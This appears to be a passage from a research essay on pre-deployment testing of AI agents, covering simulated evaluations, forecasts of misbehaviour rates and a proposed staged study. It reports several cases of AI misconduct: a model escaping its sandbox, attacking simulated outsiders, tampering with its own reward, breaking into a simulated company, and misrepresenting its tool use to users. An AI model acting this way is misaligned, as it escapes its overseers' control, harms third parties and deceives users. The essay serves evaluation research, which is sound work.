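Removing every impossible task can also hide serious problems. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how Mythos 5 would behave on the real internet. The company had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which used extra training environments that taught the model to accept failure. Employees found the version without them more usable, and tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic therefore released that version, a decision it now considers a mistake.

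To study how cheating affects conduct, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where earlier models had cheated or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. Another model generated the output of every command, so no real system was at risk. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outsiders and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

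In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, a model could get the flag only by taking over a package service and then breaking into the simulated company. The cheating model did so in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The cheating model's result shows that the simulation could bring out an attack in a model inclined to make one, so the absence of attacks by the production models is more informative than it would be alone.

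One of the eight was Mythos 5, which did severe harm in most runs of Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag scenario. In the Hugging Face scenario, models were told that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, which may have removed their incentive to do so. Opus 5 was similarly inconsistent. When Anthropic placed it at the decisive moments of two incidents, it held back every time in one and almost never in the other.

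If one simulation can't reliably predict what happens in another, evaluators have little reason to trust a single simulation to predict behaviour on the open internet. They should use many different scenarios and consider the worst result as well as the average. They should also account for how researchers choose scenarios. Anthropic (2026) describes a survey of 14 models from six companies as a record of what researchers find when they look for misconduct. Such work can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it will occur in ordinary use.

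### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

The clearest published test of such forecasts comes from chat, where developers can check their predictions after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, and made similar forecasts for earlier models after the fact. The work drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

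For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Tests built from prompts that had previously caused trouble were right in 7 of 13, about as often as a coin toss, although evaluators usually prefer difficult prompts because they reveal more failures.

According to OpenAI, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave better estimates than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall. It did better mainly where rates changed substantially, which is also where a forecast matters most.

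The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, they also simulated GPT-5.4 using conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

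This is a concern for staged tests because each new stage replaces something simulated with something real. OpenAI has made progress on simulating tools for coding agents by giving the simulating model a copy of the project's files, examples of real tool results and a record of the original session. Another model could then barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. Evaluators who give an agent access to a service for the first time have no record of earlier sessions to give the simulating model.

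OpenAI's chat method also examines one reply at a time and, in these experiments, could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Evaluators can estimate rarer events with a technique from flood forecasting, which uses moderately high floods to estimate the size of the worst one in a century. They would estimate the chance of a violation on each task, then measure how quickly the number of risky tasks falls as that chance rises.

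Suppose that 10% of rehearsal tasks have at least a 0.1% chance of a violation, and 1% of tasks have at least a 1% chance. If the same pattern continues, the share of tasks with a chance of at least *p* is

*S*(*p*) = 0.0001 / *p*.

About one task in 1,000 would then have at least a 10% chance of a violation. An evaluator who had tried only 100 tasks would probably not have seen one that risky, but could still plan for it.

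The forecast assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones and that the pattern continues beyond the data. It also requires evaluators to measure small probabilities accurately. If a task has a 0.1% chance of producing a violation, they need to run it 3,000 times to see an average of three. Most importantly, the forecast assumes that the set-up stays the same. An agent with no way to publish anything cannot publish malware, and no pattern in those results can show what it will do once it has that access. The technique can help predict the results of more runs at one stage, but not how the agent will behave at the next.

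### A study that compares adjacent stages

None of these experiments ran the same agent on the same tasks at two adjacent stages of real access, with predictions recorded beforehand. The website-hosting example would suit such a study. An evaluator could prepare 300 different websites and have one version of the model build each of them under three conditions, for 900 runs in total:

- **Reading only.** The agent reads the three documentation sites and leaves its finished files for a person to publish.
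- **Simulated publishing.** The agent also publishes the website through a simulated hosting company, as in stage 3.
- **Real publishing.** The agent uses a supplied account at the real company, which has agreed to take part, as in stage 4.

The model, harness, reasoning budget and monitor stay the same, and every run starts from a clean state. The prompt must also be identical and true in every condition. It can tell the model to treat every service as real, but it can't say that every service is real, because that would be false in the simulation.

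Before the real runs, the team writes down how often it expects the agent to succeed, make a harmless probe or attempt something serious. Someone outside the team keeps these predictions. The predictions should include a forecast that the rates will match those in the simulated condition, since that forecast was hard to beat in OpenAI's work. The team also has to freeze its method of counting violations. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, but the forecasts used a method updated after GPT-5.4's release. A stricter study would avoid such an update.

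Suppose that the agent makes harmless probes in 2% of runs when it can only read, 3% when publishing is simulated and 6% when it is real. The overall change is then

6% / 2% = (3% / 2%) × (6% / 3%) = 1.5 × 2 = 3.

A factor of 1.5 comes from the ability to publish, and a factor of 2 comes from the change from a simulated company to a real one. Evaluators could reduce the second effect with a better simulation, but the first would remain.

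Using the same websites in each condition also makes chance easier to rule out. In this example, there are 9 probes with the simulated company and 18 with the real one. Suppose 6 websites led to a probe in both conditions. Then 3 led to one only with the simulated company, and 12 only with the real one. If the two conditions were equally likely to produce a probe, 12 or more of those 15 websites would lead to one only with the real company about 2% of the time.

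The study could not measure serious attempts nearly as well. At a rate below 1%, the evaluator would expect fewer than three in 300 runs, and should stop the batch after the first one at the real company. The main comparison would therefore have to use harmless probes, but the number of probes may not correlate with the number of serious attempts. The team could check this in simulation by testing whether models that make more probes also make more serious attempts.

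A harder problem to fix is that only agents that behaved safely in the closed simulation would reach the real condition. The study could therefore find agents that looked safe in the simulation and then misbehaved, but not agents that looked dangerous and would have behaved well, because nobody should give those agents real access. Replacing the real company with a realistic service that the evaluator owns would be safer, but would again raise the question of whether the agent believes the service is real.

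The test would also need more than one model. Results from 300 websites would show how well the prediction worked for one model, but the differences between Mythos 5 and its successors suggest that another might respond quite differently. Developers and AI institutes could share the work by using the same tasks and publishing every prediction, including the inaccurate ones.

With results from perhaps ten models, evaluators could set a safety margin. If violations were never more than three times as common at the real company as in the simulation, a team that wanted a rate below 1% at the next stage could require a rate below 0.33% at the current one. Showing this would take about 900 runs without a violation, instead of 300. If the real rate ranged from a tenth of the simulated rate to twenty times it, a team would need about 6,000 such runs. Most teams would then do better to base the decision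 on barriers and monitors they had tested directly.
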